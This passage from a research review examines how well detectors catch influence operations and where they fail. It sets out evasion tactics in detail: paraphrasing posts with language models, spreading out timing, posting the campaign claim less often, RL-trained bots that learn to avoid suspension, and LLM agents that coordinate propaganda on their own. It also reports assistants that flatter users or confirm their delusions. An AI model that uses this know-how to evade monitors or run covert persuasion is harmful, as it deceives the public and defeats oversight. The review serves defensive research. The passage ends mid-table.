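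Language models did better when asked to predict the belief change itself, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46. Their predictions are still not much use for judging an individual conversation, because the typical error was 20 to 22 points. The real changes had a standard deviation of about 22, so guessing the average change for everybody would have been nearly as accurate. The models were also given each person's starting belief, which an outside monitor wouldn't have.

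Detectors that look for persuasion techniques have the opposite problem of finding them almost everywhere. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, simulated everyday conversations with five language models on subjects such as marketing and mental health. Without any instruction to persuade, 7,654 of the models' 7,657 replies contained at least one technique, compared with 63.4% of popular human replies to the same questions on Reddit. The most common technique was an appeal to logic. Asking the models to persuade could barely raise their total, but it did change the mix of techniques, and the share of replies that encouraged the user to reflect fell from about 21% to under 4%. The absence of such encouragement might therefore be a more useful signal for a monitor than the presence of persuasion techniques.

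Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, try to score a statement's effect on the listener instead of its wording. In their simulations, one language model talks to another, and a third estimates what the listener believes after each statement. The score measures how far those beliefs are from the truth. Suppose a house has no garage and the seller says there is plenty of room for the buyer's cars. The statement may be literally true, but if the buyer now expects a garage, the score rises. This score matched human judgements of deception better than the existing measures they tested, including counts of false statements.

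To use such a score, an auditor has to know the facts and estimate what a real customer believes, which is easier for garages than for investments or personal conflicts. The score would also miss the airline's reply, because the customer knew all along that the refund was worth $420 and the voucher $150, and could have taken the voucher without believing anything false about either.

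## What detector accuracy means when manipulation is rare

Manipulation is far more common in most detector tests than in actual use. Half the replies in Jiang and colleagues' test sets were exploitative, and half the accounts in Schneider and colleagues' tests were Russian. On a real platform nearly every account is innocent, so a detector that was right about almost every account it flagged in testing could be wrong about most of those it flags in use, even with the same recall and false-positive rate.

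### From recall to precision

Suppose a platform has 10 million accounts, and 10,000 of them (0.1%) belong to influence operations. Its detector has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It correctly flags 9,000 accounts and wrongly flags 99,900 of the other 9,990,000. Only 9,000 of the 108,900 flagged accounts belong to influence operations, so the detector's precision is about 8%.

This is an application of Bayes' rule. With recall r, false-positive rate f and base rate b,

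precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b))

The numerator is the share of all accounts that the detector correctly flags, and the denominator is the total share it flags. A flag multiplies the odds that an account belongs to an operation by r/f, which is 90 here. That is strong evidence, but the odds start at 1 to 999, so they rise only to about 1 to 11.

The same detector at other base rates gives:

| Base rate | Precision | F1 |
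|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.9% | 0.94 |
| 5% | 83% | 0.86 |
| 1% | 48% | 0.62 |
| 0.1% | 8% | 0.15 |
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 0.02 |

AUC would be the same in every row, so a detector can have a high AUC but low average precision against a quiet campaign.

Higher recall would barely improve precision. Even if the detector caught all 10,000 accounts, its precision would still be only 9%. To reach 90% precision at its original recall, the detector could wrongly flag only about 1,000 innocent accounts, a false-positive rate of 0.01%. Small tests can't confirm a rate that low. In a test on 1,000 innocent accounts, a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.01% would probably flag none, but so would one with a rate of 0.05%, which would have a precision of 64% on this platform.

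The same mistakes can look rare or common depending on the denominator. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content posted on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. The Post Millennial's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes* reports, also from Meta's figures, that about one in ten removals was a mistake. These figures cover every kind of rule violation, and influence operations are much rarer than most other kinds.

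### Checking the flags

If a reviewer needs ten minutes per account, checking 108,900 flags takes 18,150 hours, or about ten people working full time for a year. Of those hours, 16,650 would go to innocent accounts. The total review time averages about two hours for each operation account found. A platform with a billion accounts and the same rates would need about a thousand reviewers. Ten minutes is optimistic, because reviewers can rarely tell from a single profile who is behind it.

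A second screen could do much of this review. Suppose it examines only the flagged accounts and has the same error rates as the first. It keeps 8,100 of the 9,000 operation accounts and 999 of the 99,900 innocent ones. Precision rises to 89% and the review takes about 1,500 hours, but recall falls to 81%.

That calculation assumes the two screens make their mistakes independently, so an innocent account that the first screen flags is no more likely than any other innocent account to be flagged by the second. If the second screen also flags 10% of the first one's false alarms instead of 1%, precision is 45%. If it flags 30% of them, precision is 21%.

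In practice, detectors share mistakes because the same innocent behaviour sets off several of them. Volunteers in a campaign office may post the same link within a minute of one another, use similar wording and share an internet connection. A timing detector, a text detector and a check of network addresses could all flag them. A platform should therefore measure the second detector's false-positive rate on innocent accounts that the first one flagged, because its rate on random accounts is a poor predictor of its rate on these.

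Human review doesn't guarantee independence either. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from Meta, point out that second reviewers and auditors share a rulebook, training and tools with the system they check. If the rulebook is wrong, they will all make the same mistakes. Meta is also automating review. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, reports that AI was doing half of the company's content review by June 2026 and that the company planned to replace 90% of its review staff. Automation makes review cheaper, but if the reviewing model learned from the same labels as the detector, it may repeat many of the detector's errors.

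Appeals offer a partial check on precision, because the person who contests a removal isn't part of the system. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a platform that promises 97% precision, makes a million removals and reverses 47,000 of them on appeal. If all the reversals were justified, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong. Even if some reversals were mistaken, the platform missed its target unless more than a third of them were. A low number of reversals wouldn't show that precision was high, since many people never appeal.

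Staged screening also permanently loses any case that the first stage discards. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a small model to discard irrelevant conversations with Anthropic's Claude, such as purely technical ones, before a larger model graded the rest. The small model kept almost 90% of the target conversations, and the others never reached the larger model. It usually makes sense to set a loose threshold at the first stage and stricter ones later.

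### How rare manipulation really is

The 0.1% in the example is a guess, and nobody has a good measurement. Platforms do publish estimates of fake accounts. Meta's *Report March 2026* (2026), submitted under the EU's code on disinformation, puts them at about 4% of Facebook's daily users in the third quarter of 2025 and 5% in the fourth.

An increase like this can occur without more fakes appearing. Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a filing for investors, gives an estimate of under 5% for all its apps combined and attributes the rise since its previous estimate to a change of method. Staff make the estimate by judging a limited sample of accounts, and encryption restricts what they can see on WhatsApp. The estimate also excludes anyone who has a genuine active account, so an operator with a personal profile and fifty false ones wouldn't count.

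Most fake accounts have nothing to do with influence operations. The definition in Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* includes personal profiles that people make for a pet or a business, and many of the malicious accounts are there to make money from spam. Meta (2026) told a committee of British MPs that it had acted against about 1.1 billion fake Facebook accounts in the last quarter of 2025. Its latest threat report covered six covert networks with about 1,450 Facebook accounts in total, or one for roughly every 760,000 fake accounts. The two counts cover different periods. The second also includes only networks that Meta caught, so a rate calculated from it would be too low by an unknown amount. Still, 5% is far too high as a base rate for influence operations.

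Operations can be more common within a single topic. In the four Twitter discussions that Smith and colleagues studied, known campaigns made up between 0.05% and 0.30% of accounts. They chose topics where they knew campaigns had been active, so these rates are probably higher than usual. For the Black Lives Matter discussion of June 2016, they could collect ordinary tweets only if these were still online in July 2023, which reduces the number of ordinary accounts in the sample and raises the rate further. But the true rates would be higher than measured if Twitter missed some campaigns. Smith and colleagues also cite Twitter's own estimate that Russia's Internet Research Agency produced about 0.74% of tweets about the 2016 American election, but that is a share of tweets rather than accounts, and a few busy accounts can write many tweets.

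Outside researchers have often tried to count bots instead, but *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022) argues that their method is circular. The paper examines studies that used Botometer, software that scored how much a Twitter account resembled a bot. One Botometer score is based on the assumption that half of all accounts are bots, and another on the assumption that 15% are. Suppose an account's behaviour is ten times as common among bots as among people. The probability that the account is a bot is 91% under the first assumption and 64% under the second, but only 1% if bots make up 0.1% of accounts. Researchers who choose a score and a threshold are therefore assuming how common bots are, which is what they want to measure.

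Being a bot is also a poor indicator of manipulation. *Information Pathways in Online Science Communication* (2026) found no significant difference in bot scores between coordinated accounts and others in Twitter discussions of COVID-19. Many of the highest-scoring accounts were openly automated and shared new papers, and about one in six had a word such as "bot" or "preprint" in its name.

Even the total number of users can be doubtful. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, found that YouTube had reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. SpaceX, which owns X, acknowledged in a filing that its count of X accounts "may include fake, spam or bot accounts", according to Techdirt's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Shows Elon’s Twitter ‘Business Genius’ Was A Fantasy*.

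The best available figure for conversations with AI measures a related problem. Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 and found severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in 0.076% of them. In these conversations, the assistant did things like confirm a delusion or supply invented information. It mostly agreed too eagerly with what the user already believed, so the figure doesn't show how often an operator secretly steers people. At a base rate of 0.076%, the detector in the example would have a precision of about 6%.

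### Counting manipulation without naming anyone

A regulator may only want to know how much manipulation there is. It doesn't have to identify the accounts, so it can tolerate false alarms if it knows how many to subtract. The Rogan-Gladen correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to adjust for imperfect medical tests, does this:

estimated base rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

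Specificity is 1 minus the false-positive rate, or 99% in the example. The detector flagged 1.089% of accounts, so the estimate is (0.01089 − 0.01) / 0.89 = 0.001. This equals the true base rate, even though 92% of the detector's flags are wrong.

The calculation is fragile because it subtracts one small number from another of almost the same size. Suppose the true specificity is 98.9% but the analyst assumes 99%. The detector now flags 1.189% of accounts, and the estimate is 0.21%, or about 21,000 accounts instead of 10,000. If the true specificity is 99.1%, the detector flags only 0.989%, and the estimate is slightly below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the correction in a study of peer review, sets such results to zero. An error of a tenth of a percentage point in specificity can therefore reduce the estimate to zero or roughly double it. Errors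 in recall matter much less. If recall is really 80%, the estimate is about 8,900 accounts.

To measure a false-positive rate of 1% to within 0.1 percentage points, with 95% confidence, the analyst needs about 38,000 accounts known to be innocent. Estimating the base rate to within about 10% would take 3.8 million. The analyst can't assume that randomly chosen accounts are innocent, because the measured false-positive rate would then equal the flagged share and the estimated base rate would be zero.

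The correction works much better for common problems. In *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security flaws in add-ons for AI agents, it changed the estimate from 26.1% to 26.5%. If the specificity had been one percentage point lower, the corrected estimate would have been 25.5%. When a monitor flags nothing, there is nothing to correct. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language model that checked AI agents handling transactions and raised no flags in one batch. The model caught only about a fifth of known problem patterns, so the lack of flags was weak evidence that the batch had no problems.

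Rare cases are easier to count if a search first narrows the pool. In *Counting the Uncounted*, Rafe and Das (2026) estimated how many Texas crash reports mention a pregnant person. About 1 in 900 do, which is close to the base rate in the example. A simple keyword search reduced 5,018,079 reports to 6,840 candidates, and a language model confirmed 5,333 of them. Because 78% of the candidates were genuine, small errors in specificity could no longer distort the count much. Rafe and Das then ran the same model on about 500,000 of the remaining reports to estimate how many the search had missed, and people checked a sample of its answers. The final estimate was 5,467, with a 95% interval from 5,306 to 5,577.

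The platform in the example could similarly have reviewers check a random 1,000 of the 108,900 flagged accounts. They would find about 83 that belonged to operations, which implies between roughly 7,000 and 11,000 among all the flagged accounts. They could then check a random 10,000 of the other 9.9 million accounts. If none belonged to an operation, at most about 3,000 operation accounts would be likely to remain among those unflagged accounts. The platform could then estimate a total between 7,000 and 14,000 without knowing the detector's specificity.

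This depends on reviewers who hardly ever make mistakes. If they wrongly judged 1% of the unflagged accounts to be manipulative, they would report about 100 in their sample, and the platform would conclude that it had missed 99,000. In a milder example of this effect, Meta's estimate of how often Instagram users see nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in one quarter, which Meta attributes to changes in reviewer training and workflows.

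Crash reports are also easier to read than covert campaigns, whose operators try to leave nothing for a reviewer to find. Even the Texas crash reports mentioned at most about 3% of the pregnant drivers expected from birth statistics. Correcting for misread records can't recover cases that nobody recorded, and a well-hidden account may look innocent to both the detector and the reviewer.

### When a low base rate matters less

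A precision of 8% describes a detector that gives each account a single yes or no. Platforms usually have more evidence than that. Each further independent signal multiplies the odds again, which is why Trokhymovych and colleagues could identify bots much better from 20 posts than from one.

Judging accounts in groups can work even better than adding a second screen. Suppose the platform sorts its accounts into groups of 50 that share some technical trace, such as a device, and the 10,000 operation accounts fill 200 of these groups. In a typical operation group, the detector flags 45 members. In an innocent group, it flags no more than one member about 90% of the time, and the chance of ten or more flags is below one in ten billion. If the platform acted only on groups with at least ten flags, it would catch practically every operation group and no innocent ones. As with a second screen,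 this assumes that the detector's mistakes are independent. A fan club whose members all behave alike could easily produce ten flags. The platform also couldn't group an operation's accounts together if they left no shared trace.

Smith and colleagues show that combining account characteristics with hashtags can improve detection. In the Xinjiang discussion, average precision was 0.41 with account characteristics alone, 0.17 with hashtags alone and 0.90 with both. One run of their model identified all 89 accounts in one release of Chinese campaign data with no false positives, although these were only about 0.02% of the accounts in the discussion. They chose that run afterwards because it matched the labels well, so an analyst without labels couldn't count on getting this result. In the Black Lives Matter discussion, combining the two kinds of clue raised average precision only from 0.08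 to 0.13.

A monitor can also focus on topics where manipulation is more common. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for the distortions they studied in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development. At the example's error rates, precision would be 89% for relationships and lifestyle and below 48% for software development. Software development made up about 40% of conversations, so skipping it would also save a lot of work.

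How much precision is enough depends on what happens to a flagged account. Let p be the probability that the account belongs to an operation, h the harm of acting against an innocent one and m the harm of leaving an operation's account alone. If the action works, it does more good than harm when

p > h / (h + m)

A platform that considers a wrongful ban nine times as bad as a missed account should ban an account only if the probability that it is manipulative is above 90%. If asking an innocent person for a phone number does a fiftieth as much harm as missing a manipulative account, a probability of 2% is enough to justify asking. If 8% of flagged accounts are manipulative, the platform would be justified in asking them for phone numbers but not in banning them.

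The platform can also respond differently to different flags. Suppose a stricter threshold catches half the operation accounts with a false-positive rate of 0.005%. It flags 5,000 operation accounts and about 500 innocent ones, so precision is 91% and the platform could ban the flagged accounts, ideally after a review. The accounts flagged only at the looser threshold include 4,000 operation accounts and about 99,400 innocent ones. Precision for this group is about 4%, which is still high enough to justify asking for a phone number.

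Mild measures are also easier for operators to get around. An operator with many SIM cards will pass a phone check, so the platform inconveniences 99,400 people to stop only the operators who don't have spare cards. Quietly showing an account's posts to fewer people is harder to evade, but users who never find out can't appeal, so the platform loses a way to learn how often it was wrong.

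## How campaigns evade detectors

Operators can change their behaviour once they know what a detector looks for. If a platform searches for copied text, a language model can reword every post. If it searches for accounts that post at the same moment, a scheduling program can spread the posts over an afternoon. Researchers have measured how far such changes lower the scores of several common detectors, but they have much less evidence about what operators lose by making them.

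### Fictional campaigns among real channels

*TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) hid AI-written campaigns in data from Telegram, a messaging app whose channels broadcast posts to subscribers and forward one another's posts. The researchers collected 1.07 million messages that 195 public channels posted in English and Russian between March and August 2025. About a fifth concerned the conflicts between Israel and Gaza and between Israel and Iran. The researchers added invented channels to the data but posted nothing on Telegram itself. Because they had created the campaigns, they knew exactly which channels took part, a certainty that takedown data can't provide.

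Each campaign had 5, 10 or 20 channels. A language model gave each channel the writing style of a real one and wrote ten ordinary posts a day about the news as cover. The channel also published one or four posts a day that pushed the campaign's claim. All the claims were fictional. Some named an invented organisation, such as a relief group that supposedly diverted aid convoys, and others were vague rumours, such as one that a new humanitarian corridor would open. The 20 campaigns differed in wording, timing, size, use of links and how busy the news was. The researchers generated each campaign three times.

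They tested five detectors, each of which looked for one kind of similarity between channels: identical text, shared links, posts in the same two-minute windows, similar wording, or similar meaning. To compare meanings, a language model converts each post into a list of numbers, and posts that mean similar things get similar numbers even if one is in Russian and the other in English. The table shows the AUC for eight of the campaigns, all with ten channels:

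| Campaign | Identical text | Shared links | Synchrony | Similar wording | Similar meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied text, posted within 5 minutes | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Copied text, spread over 6 hours | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, within 5 minutes | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, over 6 hours | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, over 6 hours, with a link | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
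| Reworded vague rumour, over 6 hours | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| The same, but one campaign post a day | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Vague rumour in each channel's own voice, over 6 hours, one a day | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Rewording the posts reduced the identical-text detector's performance from perfect to chance or slightly worse. It probably did worse than chance because some real channels repost identical text, which makes them look more suspicious than a campaign that never does. Across all 20 campaigns, the synchrony detector scored 0.95 to 0.97 when the channels posted within five minutes of one another and 0.42 to 0.54 when they spread the posts over six hours. The link detector worked only when the posts carried the campaign's link.

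Antonakaki and Ioannidis conclude that an operator with a language model can remove all three signals without losing anything. That seems right for rewording, but dropping the link would hurt a campaign meant to bring readers to a website, such as that of the supposed institute in Israel that OpenAI investigated. Spreading posts over six hours could also prevent the burst of activity that gets a topic onto a platform's trending list, if it has one.

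Paraphrasing only partly hid the similar wording, because the reworded posts still repeated the invented names. The wording detector did worse on vague rumours and on small campaigns, with an AUC of 0.63 for five channels. The meaning detector found every campaign that published four campaign posts a day, including those that mixed languages or ran during the first two weeks of the war between Iran and Israel.

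### Why quiet campaigns disappear

Two of the 20 campaigns published only one campaign post per channel per day, and the way the meaning detector computes its score explains why it struggled with them. If channels i and j published n_i and n_j original posts, and c_ij pairs of those posts match, the strength of their tie is

w_ij = c_ij / √(n_i · n_j)

A channel's score is the sum of its five strongest ties to other channels. Suppose every campaign post matches one post from each of the other campaign channels. A channel that publishes 14 posts a day, 4 of them for the campaign, has ties of 4/14, or 0.29, and a score of about 1.4. If it publishes 11 posts a day, 1 of them for the campaign, its ties are 1/11, or 0.09, and its score is about 0.45.

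Real channels also publish matching posts, because they cover the same events and relay the same news agencies. In a calm week their median score was 0.14, but a tenth of them scored above 0.44. A loud campaign scores far above nearly all of them, while a quiet one scores about the same as the most repetitive real channels. Monitoring for longer doesn't raise the campaign's score, because matches and total posts grow at the same rate.

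The AUC of 0.94 means that about 12 of the 195 real channels ranked as more suspicious than a typical campaign channel. At 0.87, about 25 did. Average precision was only 0.32 and 0.18, respectively. An analyst who reviewed the ten most suspicious channels would have found one campaign channel in the first case and usually none in the second. Catching 80% of the harder-to-detect campaign's channels would have meant wrongly flagging about 17% of the real channels, with much higher rates in some political communities than in others.

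Ten of the 205 channels in the test belonged to campaigns. That is about 5%, far more than would be expected across all of Telegram, which made detection easier. But the detectors only compared public posts over two weeks, without using information about how old a channel was or who ran it, which made detection harder. A platform could have noticed that the campaign channels were all new.

### When ordinary posts are machine-written too

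Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulation of Telegram, and every detector failed in it. A language model imitated 100 of the real channels, writing posts in their style and choosing what to forward. Another 20 channels, run by officials and state media, replayed their real posts to supply the simulated channels with news of events. When the researchers added campaigns with four posts a day, the meaning detector's AUC was between 0.57 and 0.61. To catch 80% of the campaign channels, it had to flag more than half of the other channels.

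The simulated channels were too alike. They reacted to the same news in the same model's style, and their median score on the meaning detector was 6.1, about 40 times the real channels' 0.14. Campaign channels in the simulation also diluted the signal by publishing about 45 cover posts a day instead of 10. Dilution can't be the main cause, though, because even with 10 cover posts a day, the campaign posts would account for a score of only about 1.4, well below 6.1.

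The researchers take this partly as a warning that ordinary posts could become more alike, and give campaigns better cover, if more people write or rewrite their posts with AI. Trokhymovych and colleagues cite a study that found AI-written text on social media has already risen substantially since 2022. That rise doesn't show how much more alike posts have become, and the figure of 40 is a poor guide to it. One model wrote everything in the simulation, with no memory beyond a few sample posts and the last six hours of its feed. About half of its posts over the summer were about the conflict, compared with about a quarter of real posts. People who use AI choose different models and bring their own opinions, so real posts should stay more varied than the simulated ones.

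The simulation also shows how a successful campaign can hide among the people it persuades. When ordinary simulated channels could see a reworded campaign, 15 of them published their own versions of its claim within a week, in 46 posts in one run and 31 in the other. None did when they couldn't see the campaign. The meaning detector then flagged 11 of these 15 channels as members of the campaign. The detector can't distinguish members from converts by what they post, so a monitor would have to look at who started the claim and what each channel posted before.

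### Bots that learn

The Telegram campaigns followed a fixed plan. An operator could instead use software that learns by trial and error which behaviour gets accounts suspended. Researchers have studied such software for some time, for example in *Socialbots on Fire* (Le, Tran-Thanh and Lee, 2021). *Reinforcement-Learning Based Covert Social Influence Operations* (Kumar, La Gatta and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of software on people.

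In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and repeats those that earn a reward. One such program controlled 80 bots in four campaigns on topics such as a wealth tax and the safety of genetically modified food. It decided when each bot should post, like, follow or do nothing. It earned rewards when bots gained human followers and moved other accounts' sentiment towards the campaign's position, and lost points when an automatic detector suspended a bot. After training on simulated users, the bots spent five days on a purpose-built social network with human users. Of the 225 people recruited, 86 took part. The program had been trained to evade only the automatic detector, not to fool people.

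*Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) compares human and AI detectors using the data. Participants reported accounts they suspected, and the researchers gave more weight to reports from people who were better at spotting bots. The combined reports had a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 0.51, for an F1 of 0.58. Thirty-eight of the 80 bots went unreported, and the participants, who got no feedback, didn't improve over the five days.

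Existing AI detectors did no better. Among those that didn't flag nearly every account, the best also had an F1 of 0.58. One detector got 0.68 by flagging every account, since about half of the scored accounts were bots. The bots were hard to find, but it's unclear how much of that came from learning, because the researchers had no comparison group of bots that didn't learn, and detectors often do badly on a network they weren't trained for.

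Training the detectors on some of the experiment's own accounts helped a lot. The F1 of the best one, a language model, rose from 0.48 to 0.75. A weighted combination of detectors and human reports reached a precision of 0.87 with a recall of 0.68. (La Gatta and colleagues report an F1 of 0.80 for a different combination, but that combination's precision and recall were both below 0.75, and F1 can't exceed both, so the figure must be an error.) As in other tests with random splits, the training accounts came from the same four campaigns as the test accounts, so the gains show what a platform could do after it has identified part of a campaign.

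Detectors can also keep learning while the bots do. In *Enhancing LLM-Based Social Bot via an Adversarial Learning Framework*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) alternately trained a bot and a detector. The bot wrote several versions of its tweets and learned to prefer those the detector rated as most human, and the detector then trained on the bot's new output. When each new detector was tested against the bot from the same round, its F1 score fell from 0.85 to 0.79, 0.65, 0.56 and finally 0.55. The bot was improving faster than the detector, though it gained almost nothing in the last round.

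Training against an evasive bot can still make a detector better at finding other bots, even while it loses to that one. The detector's F1 rose from 0.42 to 0.56 on the real Twitter accounts in the original dataset. It also improved on two datasets that were not used in its training, although its scores there stayed below 0.35.

Kong and colleagues also prove that, under idealised conditions, the contest between bots and detectors ends with a bot that behaves exactly like the people it imitates, so no detector can do better than chance. But an influence operation usually needs its accounts to push something more often than ordinary users would, so perfect imitation would defeat its purpose. A campaign that aims only to make an existing opinion look more popular doesn't have this problem. Its accounts can copy genuine supporters exactly, and a monitor would need evidence beyond their behaviour,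 such as logins, to detect them.

### Agents that organise themselves

AI agents (language models that choose and carry out actions on their own) could also coordinate campaigns in place of human operators. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, simulated a social network with 10 agents that promoted a political candidate and a hashtag, and 40 that played ordinary users. In one version the campaign agents knew only their goal. In another they also knew who their teammates were, and in a third they met regularly to agree on a strategy.

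Most of the coordination arose once the campaign agents knew who their teammates were. The proportion of their re-shares that went to one another rose from 82% to 96%, and meetings didn't raise it further. The agents started to copy teammates' successful posts and boost posts that teammates had already shared, without any person telling them how. *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026) reports that a later run with 500 agents gave consistent results.

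One of the researchers, Luca Luceri, told Ballon that such campaigns could soon be "much harder to detect". The researchers didn't test this by running a detector on the simulation, and their data suggest the opposite. Coordination detectors look for accounts that write similar posts and re-share the same ones. The similarity between campaign agents' posts was about 0.9 on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with about 0.6 for ordinary agents, and campaign agents re-shared the same posts much more often. Both measures rose as the agents became better organised.

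The comparison probably exaggerates how much the campaign would stand out, since half of the ordinary agents opposed the candidate and a group of sincere supporters would also sound alike. The agents also had no instruction to avoid detection. With one, or with a penalty for suspension like the one Kumar and colleagues used, they might give up some coordination to stay hidden.

### The warning about AI swarms

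In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025; published in *Science* in January 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues expect these abilities to be combined in malicious swarms. They define such a swarm as a set of AI agents that keep persistent identities, pursue a shared goal while varying what they say, adapt to reactions in real time, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. One operator could run thousands of these accounts, test many variants of a message and slowly create the impression that most people agree with it. Detectors that look for synchronized activity could miss the accounts because they would post at different times and in different styles.

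Parts of this are already happening, but the swarm itself is a forecast. The article cites deepfakes and fabricated news outlets in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, as well as a state-backed campaign that produced more articles after adopting AI, with no loss of credibility in a survey experiment. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) wrote in October that there was "no clear evidence" of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. They expect mixed teams first, with people supplying local knowledge and judgement and AI supplying translation and variety.

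The effect on opinion is also a forecast. In the Russian operation on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. The Science article attributes this to limits on human labour that AI could remove. AI may remove the limits on the number and quality of posts, but it is less clear that better posts would reach more than the few people who already follow such accounts.

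The article's authors don't expect any defence to stop every swarm. They want to make swarms more expensive to run and more likely to be caught, and propose several measures:

- Platforms would run detectors of unusual coordination continuously and let outsiders audit them.
- Researchers would test those detectors against simulated swarms.
- Users could switch on a "shield" that labels or hides posts likely to come from a swarm.
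- Accounts could prove that a real person stands behind them without revealing who it is.
- An international network of researchers and civil society groups would publish verified reports of incidents.
- Platforms would pay nothing for swarm content and publish audited figures on bot traffic.

The article presents these as proposals and reports no trials. Later experiments bear most directly on simulation. TeleTwin suggests that a simulated network can badly mislead the people studying it if the simulated public is too uniform, because a detector that works on real posts may look useless there. Simulations may still help if researchers first check that the simulated public is as varied as the real one.

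Proof that a person is behind an account would help against the quiet campaigns that evade content detectors, because it doesn't depend on what the account posts. But many people lack identity documents, criminals can hijack verified accounts, and dissidents may not trust a promise of anonymity. A swarm could abuse shields by filing false reports to get its opponents labelled.

### What evasion costs

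A campaign that hides by posting its claim less often on each channel spreads the claim less, unless it adds channels. In TeleTwin, ten channels that each publish four campaign posts a day produce 40 campaign posts and 100 cover posts. If each channel publishes only one campaign post a day, the operator needs 40 channels and 400 cover posts to push the claim as often. A language model can easily write the extra posts, but 30 more credible channels, each with its own subscribers, are harder to get.

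NATO StratCom COE, a research centre on strategic communications, tested commercial sellers of fake activity and found that manipulation was still available at relatively low cost. Delivery varied by platform. Within 72 hours, the sellers delivered 340% of the expected comments on Instagram, about a quarter on X, and none on TikTok. A platform's defences can therefore affect what an operator gets for the money, although comments are easier to produce than accounts that people trust.

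There is little evidence on how much reach a campaign loses by staying quiet. TeleTwin doesn't model subscribers or views, so it can't be used to measure that loss. In the simulation by Orlando and colleagues, ordinary agents re-shared the average campaign post 0.75 times when the campaign agents didn't know their teammates and 1.19 times when they planned together. If coordination makes accounts easier to find, an operator who gives it up to stay hidden might lose about a third of those re-shares. The chatbot experiment by Velez and colleagues is also consistent with hidden campaigns having less influence, since covert persuasion that seldom came up barely moved opinion.

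*A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026) cites earlier research in which covert bots influenced individuals only weakly and slowly, but could spread their messages farther than pushier accounts because they didn't annoy their followers as much. A slow campaign may therefore eventually reach more people than its daily output suggests. Nobody seems to have compared a pushy and a quiet version of the same campaign on a real platform.

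The only field data on the trade-off come from a vendor. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* claims that covert pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X halved their post volume between 2024 and 2026, posted more slowly and used more images. It says the pro-Russian accounts also more often went quiet for a long stretch each day, as people do when they sleep. A typical account received only one like, share or other reaction for every 3 to 50 posts, though about 15 pro-Russian accounts a year had tens of thousands of followers.

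If this is right, operators are already accepting lower volume, though most haven't gained an audience by doing so. But the company identified the accounts with its own models and shares its full method only on request. It also left out accounts that never mention Russia, China or Ukraine, and accounts that exist to push a single story. If operators got better at hiding, the models would miss more accounts, and the measured volume could fall even if the true volume didn't.

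Defenders can also retrain their detectors, as the learning bots showed. La Gatta and colleagues tested this day by day, retraining each detector only on accounts from earlier days. Retraining on correct labels raised F1 by up to 17%. Retraining on participants' reports raised it by up to 20%, though on some days it made a detector worse. When detectors learned from their own confident guesses, the effect ranged from a 3% gain to a 7% loss. Retraining therefore depends on new labels from outside the detector, which aren't available for a campaign nobody has noticed.

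Xiong and colleagues recommend testing a detector on later posts or on another platform to find out how well it works on new campaigns. They also want the innocent accounts in a test to include people who post as often as bots do, so that a detector can't succeed just by flagging busy users.

When accounts change their behaviour to evade detection, the change itself can be detectable. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* cites studies in which coordinated accounts adjusted the intervals between their posts and changed their language to resemble genuine communities. A platform that keeps an account's history can look for such changes. According to Two Six Technologies, operators now reuse old accounts for new campaigns, and this method might help detect them, since an account that suddenly switches language, subject and active hours looks odd even if its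 new behaviour is ordinary. People also move abroad and take up new interests, so such a change would justify a closer look but not a ban.

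## What platforms and AI companies have caught and missed

Laboratory tests score detectors on campaigns that researchers built themselves or that a platform had already found. There is less evidence from the field, because when a platform removes a network, outsiders learn nothing about the networks it missed. Researchers can measure what a platform misses by buying activity they know is fake, such as likes, and counting how much of it the platform removes.

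### Fake engagement on seven platforms

*Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes such a test, which the researchers ran for NATO's StratCom Centre between September and November 2025. They registered 28 fake accounts, four on each of seven platforms, and published 126 non-political posts. Ten commercial sellers supplied more than 100,000 units of engagement, such as likes, comments, shares and views, from 30,011 accounts. The researchers checked how much of the engagement was still online after four weeks and how many of the accounts still existed after five.

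| Platform | Fake accounts removed | Fake engagement removed |
|---|---|---|
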